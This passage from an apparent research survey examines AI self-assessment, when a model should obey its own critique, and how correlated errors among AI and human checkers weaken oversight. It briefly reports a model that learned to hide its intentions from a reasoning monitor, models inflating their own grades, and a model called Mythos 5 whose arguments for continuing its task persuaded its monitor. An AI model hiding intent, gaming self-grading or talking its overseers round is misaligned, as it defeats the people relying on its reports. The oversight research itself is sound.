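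Variengien suggests that models form their self-image from what they have read about earlier AI systems rather than from their own record. During reinforcement learning they solve huge numbers of very hard problems, yet they seem not to remember doing so. This would make sense, because nothing in that training rewards a model for knowing what it can solve, and the text it learned from describes the weaker models that existed when people wrote it. A similar lag might explain why Mythos 5 distrusted clocks that showed the year 2026.

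Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, and a model might have innocent reasons for not revising its estimate. It is hard to turn a few successful programs into a score on an index, and a model can't place itself among other models if it has no idea how they would have done on the same tasks. Still, the models could have learned more about their abilities but made little effort to. To find out whether they were trapped, a researcher could run the tests and show the models their results alongside other models' scores. If the models then revised their estimates, they had only failed to gather the evidence. If they explained the results away, perhaps by deciding that the tests must have been easy, their low estimates of themselves would be distorting how they interpreted the evidence.

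A model's self-image may be fairly easy to change by other means. *The Artificial Self* describes AI identities as "incoherent and malleable". An AI can identify with its weights, its persona or its whole family of models, and telling it which to adopt can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. A belief that changes so easily is unlikely to trap the model, but a model that accepts any identity it is given can't be relied on to notice when the description is false.

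### Which failures a better model would outgrow

The natural way to fix missing knowledge is to make a model more capable. A model that gets better at algebra will catch algebraic mistakes it used to miss, in its own work and in other people's. It is less clear whether capability improves a model's access to its inner states. The two most capable models in Lindsey's study did best, but among the other seven, performance was only weakly related to capability. Even a very capable model cannot determine its own version number until someone provides it.

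Greater capability helps much less when a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't look for it. In Tsui's results, Qwen3-32B recovered from its own errors less often than the smaller Qwen3-14B, and the 235-billion-parameter version still missed two-thirds of its own. A single word or a few thousand well-chosen examples did help. Failure to look is the best supported of the three explanations for why models miss planted errors, and Kulveit's experiment suggests that it holds for some inner states too. It is also the least worrying explanation, because the problem takes so little to fix.

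The evidence that training rewards models for confirming their answers is weaker. Such rewards could explain the repeated confirmations that Kang and colleagues found, but so could a model really checking its answer and lacking the knowledge to find the mistake. Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers gives a model no credit for confirming a wrong one, and Tsui thinks it is partly why reasoning models correct themselves as well as they do.

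Even so, this kind of training might teach a model to confirm its first answers. If a model's first answer is right 99 times out of 100, it is rewarded 99 times for keeping that answer and has one chance to learn from revising it. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it would have fewer such chances, and the habit could grow stronger. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Tsui tested this. Developers could counteract the habit by training on problems hard enough that first answers are often wrong, if someone can reliably score the final answers.

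## An agent built to obey its own self-assessment

Reflection sometimes turns up a possible mistake, and a designer has to decide what the system should do about it. An obvious rule is to make the system drop any conclusion that fails its *self-assessment*, the process by which it judges whether its conclusions are justified. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, calls this rule the *veto* and argues that it can make an agent worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound, even if its self-assessment is usually right.

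Agolli's example is an AI agent that checks a software library for security holes. The agent traces how one function handles input from untrusted users and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit the function. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator hasn't found a specific mistake, and this time the warning is wrong. In its self-assessment, the agent accepts the warning with good reason, but it still believes that the function is exploitable.

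The source code is evidence about the function. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound. The agent believes something while judging that its evidence doesn't justify the belief, a state philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*. Patients with a dog phobia who say they know deep down that the dog won't hurt them are in a similar state.

### Should the belief or the judgement give way?

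The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot called Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time. Aisha's calculation was correct, and philosophers disagree about what she should now believe.

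David Christensen and others hold that the warning defeats her justification, so she should become less confident about the fuel. This fits the common reaction that heading out over the Pacific would be reckless. Michael Titelbaum holds that a rational person can't be mistaken about what rationality requires. On this view, the gauges still support Aisha's belief, and she should give up her judgement that it is unjustified. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that Aisha can keep both, because the gauges justify her belief about the fuel and the altitude justifies her doubt about her reasoning. Only Christensen's view supports the veto, though all three accept that a negative self-assessment can be wrong.

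If both may stand, Aisha seems free to use a suspicious argument to conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her. Suppose she makes ten such flights and keeps her belief about the fuel each time. She could compare each calculation with that belief, find that they agree, and count ten successes out of ten. Sophie Horowitz raised this objection, and this kind of reasoning, in which someone dismisses a warning by appealing to the conclusions it calls into question, is called *bootstrapping*. Roxanne did much the same when she checked her fuel gauge against itself.

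Christensen's principle of *Independence* rules this out. When Aisha judges whether the warning applies to her, she has to set aside the reasoning it puts in doubt. She may consider her altitude and other pilots' records, but not her own fuel calculation. One drawback is that she has to ignore evidence that may be good. The principle also becomes harder to apply as more of a reasoner's thinking comes into doubt. Aisha can set aside one calculation and still think about hypoxia, but a reasoner warned about its foundations would have to set aside nearly all of its reasoning and would have little left with which to judge the warning.

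Christensen argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that some akratic states are rational, and Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio present several families of counterexamples to the claim that none are in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021). In a much-discussed case, a person looks at a clock with no marks on its face. The minute hand is at 20 minutes past, but she can't tell its exact position. She should be most confident in 20, and a little less confident in 19 and 21. If the hand were really at 19 or 21, though, that much confidence in 20 would be more than her evidence supported. She can therefore work out that her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, even though it is the right confidence to have.

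A designer might try to avoid this dispute by treating the veto as a policy. The agent can't tell which warnings are misleading, so if most of them are right, it will do better by dropping every conclusion it is warned about than by keeping them all. Lasonen-Aarnio uses a similar argument to criticise people who keep a belief despite a credible warning, even though she thinks the belief may still be justified. It would be better to keep beliefs only when the warning is wrong, but people normally can't do that. A climber can't decide to double-check her equipment only when she has made a mistake with it, because she would have to respond to a mistake she hadn't noticed.

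Agolli replies that one part of an AI agent might have this sensitivity while another part lacks it. The process that selects which conclusions to keep could use an internal signal about the quality of the reasoning that the self-assessment cannot access.

### A thousand warned conclusions

Suppose an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning that the reasoning behind each is unsound. If nine in ten warnings are right, 900 conclusions came from unsound reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. The agent gains one point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps, and gets nothing for those it drops. Dropping everything, as the veto requires, scores 0. Keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800, so without further information the veto is the better policy.

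Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound ones and scores +50. The odds that a warned conclusion is sound start at 1 to 9, and the signal's Bayes factor of 19 raises them to 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. With equal gains and losses, following the signal beats dropping everything only if the factor is above 9, because only then is a conclusion with the signal more likely to be sound than unsound. If the signal were present for 80% of the sound conclusions and 10% of the unsound ones, a factor of 8, the agent would score 80 − 90 = −10 and would do better to drop everything.

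Agolli then gives the self-assessment its own clue, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step. The self-assessment has no access to the internal signal, and the process that keeps or drops conclusions doesn't use the clue.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's clue | Sound | Unsound | Agent, by its signal | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
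| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | drops | approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | drops | rejects |

The self-assessment approves the 60 conclusions where its clue is present, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects the 940 where the clue is absent, because only 60 of them are. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But the veto changes what the agent does only for the 101 conclusions in the second row, which the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects. It wrongly rejects 57 sound conclusions in that row and correctly rejects 44 unsound ones, so obeying it cuts the score from 50 to 37.

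The veto does badly because it acts only where the two processes disagree. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is much more common among sound conclusions. So when the agent keeps a conclusion against its self-assessment, the self-assessment is unusually likely to be wrong, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in these cases.

The figure of 920 is less impressive than it looks, because a self-assessment that rejected every conclusion would be right 900 times, and the internal signal alone is right 950 times. The result also depends on giving sound and unsound conclusions equal weight, as Agolli acknowledges. If the agent lost two points for keeping an unsound conclusion, it would score 5 by following its signal and 36 by also obeying the veto. The veto is the better rule whenever keeping an unsound conclusion loses more than about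 1.3 times what keeping a sound one gains. Equal weights might suit an agent whose false alarms waste a few minutes of a programmer's time, but not one that concludes that the website it is about to attack isn't real.

### Agreement as a training target

A developer might reward the agent in training whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, instead of imposing a veto. The agent could earn this reward by giving up the conclusions its self-assessment rejects, or by learning to approve whatever conclusions it keeps. Agolli calls the second the *echo*.

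An auditing agent might conclude that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in this ledger aren't unique and nothing else supports the conclusion. In its self-assessment, the agent might correctly judge the conclusion unsupported, yet keep it. If training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree only teaches it to endorse whatever it concludes, it will make the same mistake and no longer flag it. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar within a single conversation when it lowered a 5% doubt to 1 or 2% rather than stop.

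When an agent disagrees with its own self-assessment, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two needs repair. Agolli imagines two agents that each have 1,000 warned conclusions, of which 100 are sound. Each agent keeps 140 of them, while its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. Each agent's score is the number of sound conclusions it keeps minus the number of unsound ones. The first agent keeps 95 sound conclusions, so letting its self-assessment veto them all would lower its score from +50 to 0. The second keeps 45, so the same veto would raise its score from −50 to 0. A developer who looked only at how often each agent disagreed with itself would see no difference.

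An echo also loses useful information. In the earlier example, the agent kept 140 conclusions. The self-assessment rejected 101 of them, of which 44 were unsound, and approved 39, of which 1 was unsound. Once the self-assessment approves all 140, nobody can use it to find the risky ones. Disagreement can also increase when an agent gets better. If the auditing agent had at first missed the problem with its invoice, learning to see it would create a new conflict.

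Agolli points to related failures in two experiments that trained real models. In one, models' own grades determined their rewards, and the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. In the other, a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning eventually learned to hide its intentions. Neither experiment rewarded agreement between beliefs and self-assessments, so they are only indirect evidence of what such a reward would do.

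### Criticism that leads to a check

Agolli's alternative is a principle called *Comparative Authority*. When an agent still holds a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it has a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. A designer should let the self-assessment force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's judgement in such conflicts.

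The same example can be used to test the objection. Suppose the agent also reports its 140 conclusions to other investigators, gaining a point for each sound report and losing one for each unsound report. For 0.2 points, it can first have a conclusion verified, which reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and it then reports the conclusion only if it was. Reporting all 140 unchecked earns 50 points, and verifying all of them earns 95 − 28 = 67. If the agent verifies only the 101 that its self-assessment rejects, it earns 36.8 from those and 37 from the other 39, for a total of 73.8. The self-assessment would do harm if it forced the agent to withdraw conclusions, but it is a good guide to which ones need checking.

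Agolli would also give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to a record of how often the agent has been right to keep conclusions after a warning. In the example, the self-assessment would then approve all 140 kept conclusions and the conflict would end. Using such a record isn't bootstrapping if somebody compiled it by comparing the agent's conclusions with the facts. The self-assessment still needs checks of its own, or it will only repeat what it is given. An agent that is right to keep a belief may still have good reason to mark it as disputed or to delay an irreversible action.

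### Is there such a signal in language models?

The argument requires an agent with an internal signal of sound reasoning. The signal must influence what the agent keeps but be unavailable to its self-assessment. Agolli draws on several experiments that support parts of this.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from the activations of four small models whether an answer was correct. The probes worked best on activations at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model and one set of trivia questions, the probe ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 85% of the time. Asking the model whether its answer was true did so 74% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. The model's activations therefore contained information about its errors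 that was missing from its own judgments.

The model didn't necessarily use that information. Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one their probe rated highest. For some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, so the probe could use the activations to identify a right answer that the model seldom gave. However, the probes transferred poorly between unrelated tasks. They were worst at recognising errors that a model made consistently, which are the most like a blind spot, scoring only 0.59 to 0.67 on them. The models are old and small, so these figures may not carry over to current systems.

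There is better evidence that models use an internal signal when somebody challenges them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model had chosen the other one. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it had given its first choice. When they hid that choice from it, Gemma nearly always switched if its confidence had been below a certain level and rarely switched if it had been above. That level was 77% when they said the other model was right half the time, and 96% when they said it was right 70% of the time.

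This signal determines what the model keeps, but the model gives criticism too much weight. An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options provides no evidence, and should not have swayed the model. When its first choice was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would. A strict veto could make such a model worse, because it would withdraw every time it accepted a groundless objection.

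Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, altered the activations of a larger Gemma model to raise or lower its confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, so the internal signal does affect behaviour. But in all four models tested, the confidence the models stated when asked also helped to predict when they would decline, though it was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The signal and the self-assessment may therefore be less separate than in Agolli's example.

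A later experiment casts further doubt on the separation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, both in models that answer at once and in reasoning models. In two Gemma models, activations recorded just after the answer already predicted the choice, before anyone had mentioned the option of not answering. Such a self-assessment partly reports how ready the model is to stand by its answer, so the fact that a model seldom disagrees with itself is weak evidence that it is right.

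Agolli also cites models' patchy record at noticing concepts injected into their activations as evidence that self-assessment has limited access to what goes on inside a model. But Agolli concedes that no current system is known to fit the argument. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Nor has anyone shown that a signal of sound reasoning still guides a model after a credible warning, even though the model's self-assessment can't use that signal. Agolli proposes testing this with investigations whose quality is known, including some that reach true conclusions by bad reasoning. Researchers would alter the signal and see whether this changed which conclusions the agent kept but not its self-assessment. They would then alter the evaluator's record and see whether this changed the self-assessment but not which conclusions the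 agent kept.

### The risk of protecting a trapped agent

A trapped agent would want permission to keep beliefs that have been criticised. Hare's lunatic could claim to sense murderous intent in dons in a way he can't put into words when he reflects. He would be describing himself as the agent in Agolli's example, and the conflict between his belief and other people's criticism would not prove him wrong.

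An agent's confidence can also rise for bad reasons. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own first answer, it changed that answer in 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when they hid it. Its confidence also rose, although seeing its own answer gave it no new information. An agent that keeps whatever it feels confident about may therefore tend to keep what it has already said, which in a long task it might have repeated hundreds of times.

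Even a signal that developers have tested can fail in a new field. Suppose it is present for 30% of unsound conclusions there, instead of 5%. The agent in the example would then keep 95 sound conclusions and 270 unsound ones, and score −175. Comparative Authority is meant to prevent this by requiring evidence about the signal and checks on disputed conclusions. But the evidence has to come from the new field, and the check has to be able to reach a different answer. If the agent checks a conclusion using the mistaken premise that produced it, the conclusion will probably pass.

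The veto offers little protection here, since it takes effect only when the agent's self-assessment finds a fault. A counter-inductor's self-assessment finds no fault with counter-induction, so a veto would leave the rule in place. A veto could even help trap an agent that wasn't trapped before. If the agent drops a correct conclusion because of a veto, it may never find out that the conclusion was right, just as the AIXI agent never learned what would happen if it broke its habit. The agent could then keep making the same mistake in its self-assessments without seeing any evidence of it.

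A developer could guard against this by having an independent checker examine a random sample of the conclusions the veto removed. In Agolli's example, a sample of 20 would contain about 11 sound ones on average.

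## AI systems and people as checkers of an AI

An independent checker can find an error that an AI's own reflection misses, provided the checker doesn't make the same error. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in an AI's work. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker misses a tenth of the errors that got past the first, so 1% of all errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get past both.

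Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. Then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share would be 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26.

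Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations between 15 open models, using probes that judged from each model's activations whether claims were true. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family (related models from one developer) and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet choosing a checker from another family hardly helped. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and the models' own error rates predicted these figures better than family did.

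### Do stronger models err more alike?

A simple way to look for shared mistakes is to give many models the same multiple-choice test and compare their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. Two models that chose wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two of the tested models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

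Some of this agreement would occur even among unconnected checkers, because people who have never met can be drawn to the same tempting wrong option. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity with a correction for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each model only with models in the same band from different developers. Similarity rose with ability on both tests and was only slightly higher on harder questions.

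Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so two strong checkers can share more of their mistakes than two weaker ones and still let fewer errors through. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors with a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% of errors get past both. If their successors each miss 2% with a correlation of 0.6, only 1.2% do. But adding the second checker helps less than before, because it catches 39% of what the first one misses, down from 63%.

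Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), so no vote among the models could have got those right. That is about two and a half times as many shared failures as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. A few of the 17 may be faults in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

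A majority vote can also reject correct answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

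effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

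Kohli estimates the effective votes of human annotators on three such datasets at between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison favors people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. The models are also getting old, but Chen's results suggest that their successors still make correlated errors.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its test, while the errors of the weaker models correlated at 0.90. The paper covers 62 tasks and measures how far responses drift, so it is only weak evidence that two very good models can make different errors.

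### Where the shared mistakes come from

AI models may share errors because their developers all draw training data from much the same public internet. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77. However, an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who said about 50% every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

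More telling, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Human forecasters had shown a similar bias in much the same subjects before ChatGPT existed, and Spiro suggests that the models inherited it from human writing. The evidence is weak because it covers only five subject categories, but if Spiro is right, a person checking a model may share its error because the model learned it from people.

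Later training can add to the similarity. Developers may reward the same kinds of helpful answer, and Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Developers also train models on text and labels that other models wrote. A model that learns to reproduce another model's labels can also learn the wrong ones, which would make it a poor check on that model. In Kim and colleagues' data, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though no public information connects the two.

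AI judges also seem to favour answers like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained.

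Much of this apparent favouritism may come from the judge's inability to recognise a wrong answer, which would lead it to mark that answer correct whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had got wrong and compared how it voted on its own wrong answer and on another model's. On average, 89.6% of the apparent preference for its own work was also present for the other model's work. Hiding the author's name would therefore remove only a little of the problem, because the judge still couldn't recognise the wrong answer.

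### People who check with an AI's help

A model's mistakes overlap less with people's mistakes than with another model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was used as the human answer. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have scored 78.0%.

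The researchers then gave other people help. In one version, they showed each person Sonnet's three best answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The table restates the results as correct human answers per 1,000 questions.

| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People shown Sonnet's answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

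On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people gave the right answer 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. With help, they also agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. As with an agent's internal critic, a checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it does in the cases where it is needed.

In another version, Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors that people caught fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people had little to do except approve its answers.

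These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. Different people took part in each condition, and Shi and colleagues can't establish that the assignment was random. On some questions, the benchmarked Sonnet could search the web but the Sonnet giving help could not. These differences don't easily explain one result from a set of questions about deception. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people picking from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so perhaps its reasons persuaded them, much as Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded its monitor. Or people may have found the same wrong answer tempting on their own.

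Shi and colleagues tested collecting both judgements and trusting whichever party is more confident. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the better party alone. They think it is more promising to show people the evidence an AI has found without its verdict, which led to better judgement in earlier work, or to ask people for their own answer first.

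Experience using AI doesn't necessarily make people better at checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that triggered no visible warning. They fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. People who reported knowing the programming language well did better, but people with more experience with AI agents did not.

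### When people and models confirm each other

So far the checker's error has been held constant, but a checker can learn its error from the AI it checks, and the AI can then learn it back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. At each step, each person takes a new measurement and reads an estimate that an AI has formed from the group's beliefs. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent information, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

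Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The result depends on

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the probability that everyone's estimate converges to the truth is zero, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong value.

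With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by 1.21, so after 50 trips it has grown more than 13,000-fold. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the recycled confidence outweighs them, and chance errors in the early measurements decide the outcome. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the recycled confidence shrinks toward zero.

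A group above the threshold is trapped in the full sense, because it misuses every new measurement and grows more confident over time. This can happen even if everyone in it is careful and honest. The measurements stay sound, though, and someone who averaged them without looking at the AI's estimate would get the right answer.

The low threshold depends on the assumption that the AI's trust in each person doesn't shrink as the number of people grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each person's view less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would be λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out people who check facts and AI systems that learn from something other than people, both of which make the group less likely to go wrong.

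Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small language model play the people and another copy play the authority they consulted. On four political and social questions from a Reddit forum, the 100 copies' opinions converged towards one extreme. But the copies received no new evidence and the questions had no agreed answer, so the result shows convergence more than error.

To study real behaviour, they analysed about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages that touched on morals, politics or religion. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as would be expected from a feedback loop, though some other measures of variety gave weaker results. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain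 why the drops occurred. A loss of variety would be harmless if people were converging on something true.

Spiro looked for the same influence among forecasters and didn't find it. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but movement towards the actual outcome accounted for the shift. The forecasters were skilled and far more accurate than the models, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The loop's mathematics is sound, but its main assumption, that people and models double-count each other's opinions at scale, still needs evidence.

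### Which differences help

Different brand names are weak evidence that models err independently, and so are differences in what their answers mean. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their responses together. Responses that share patterns shrink more. Models whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, and differences in meaning did not improve the prediction. Groups of five models chosen for sharing few patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, but most of the shared errors remained.

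Reading models' activations instead of their words also doesn't seem to make their errors more independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. The remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

How a checker should differ from the AI it checks depends on where the error is. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 judged the original run's evidence far better than that run did, despite having the same weights, because the problem was in the text the run had accumulated. A fresh instance would be useless for finding a falsehood in the weights, but a model trained on different data has a better chance. If the falsehood is common in human writing, every model and most people may have absorbed it, so someone has to check the claim by observing the world directly.

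A checker that uses a different method can bring in that contact with the world. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents and a person ran experiments together. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, and caught slips such as a value the person had entered wrong by a factor of ten. The person checked whether the resulting images made physical sense. One participant made, noticed and fixed the error alone in only 7% to 13% of corrections.

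Incentives should matter too, although these experiments didn't vary them. Mythos 5's bad arguments all favoured continuing its task, and a checker with no task to finish has less reason to accept them. A checker that developers reward for approving work would have a reason to accept such arguments.

Checking answers for logical consistency can reveal errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But two models also pass the test if they both accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is how a system trapped in consistent but false beliefs would answer.

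Developers can measure the rest by planting known errors in an AI's work and counting how many get past all the checkers at once, since Chen's results show that comparing checkers in pairs is too optimistic. The checkers would have to work as they normally do, including any AI help they usually get. Such a test can contain only errors that people have already recognised, so it will provide little evidence about mistakes that its designers share with the people and models they are testing.

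## A capable AI that reasons badly about philosophy

Developers can plant an error in an AI's work only if they know the right answer, and much of philosophy has no agreed answers. An AI could therefore design good medicines and prove hard theorems while holding mistaken views about ethics, how to make decisions, or what makes an argument good. Its medicines would work, so people would see no reason in its record to doubt the rest of its thinking.

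Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows why evidence may not settle a philosophical question. A predictor that is right 99% of the time sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the second box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. Some philosophers conclude that it is rational to take only the second box. Others answer that the contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more, and the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Both sides agree on the average winnings from each choice, so running the experiment a thousand times wouldn't settle the dispute.

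A mistaken standard for judging arguments would be even harder to correct. Suppose an AI values simplicity in ethics so highly that it blames human bias for every intuition that conflicts with its theory. It will dismiss each new counterexample as more bias, much as Hare's lunatic explains away each friendly don. If the theory is wrong, the AI will be trapped in its error, because more time to think will only help it defend the theory.

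### Philosophy as a slow way to answer any question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptocurrency, has warned about this danger for years. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and no established method answers it. One such question is whether insects deserve moral concern. A person can notice that the case is unfamiliar, stop, and work out how to extend principles learned elsewhere. Dai contrasts this with machine-learning systems, which extrapolate almost at random in such cases. The contrast is weaker now that language models can discuss the ethics of insects fluently, but a fluent answer may still extend a principle badly.

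Philosophy may be able to tackle any kind of problem, but it is very slow. It has sometimes been most useful for finding faster methods. For example, philosophers stopped trying to settle scientific questions one at a time and worked out how science should proceed. Dai hopes people can do the same for philosophy by solving *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good.

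Until then, no known procedure guarantees progress. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but every philosophical argument may have a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds of debate is enough to settle a question. Dai compares philosophy to a machine described by Schmidhuber, which may revise its answer repeatedly and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. Suppose such a machine must determine whether a program ever stops. It writes "never stops", runs the program, and changes its answer if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, but someone who reads "never stops" after a year can't tell whether the answer will change.

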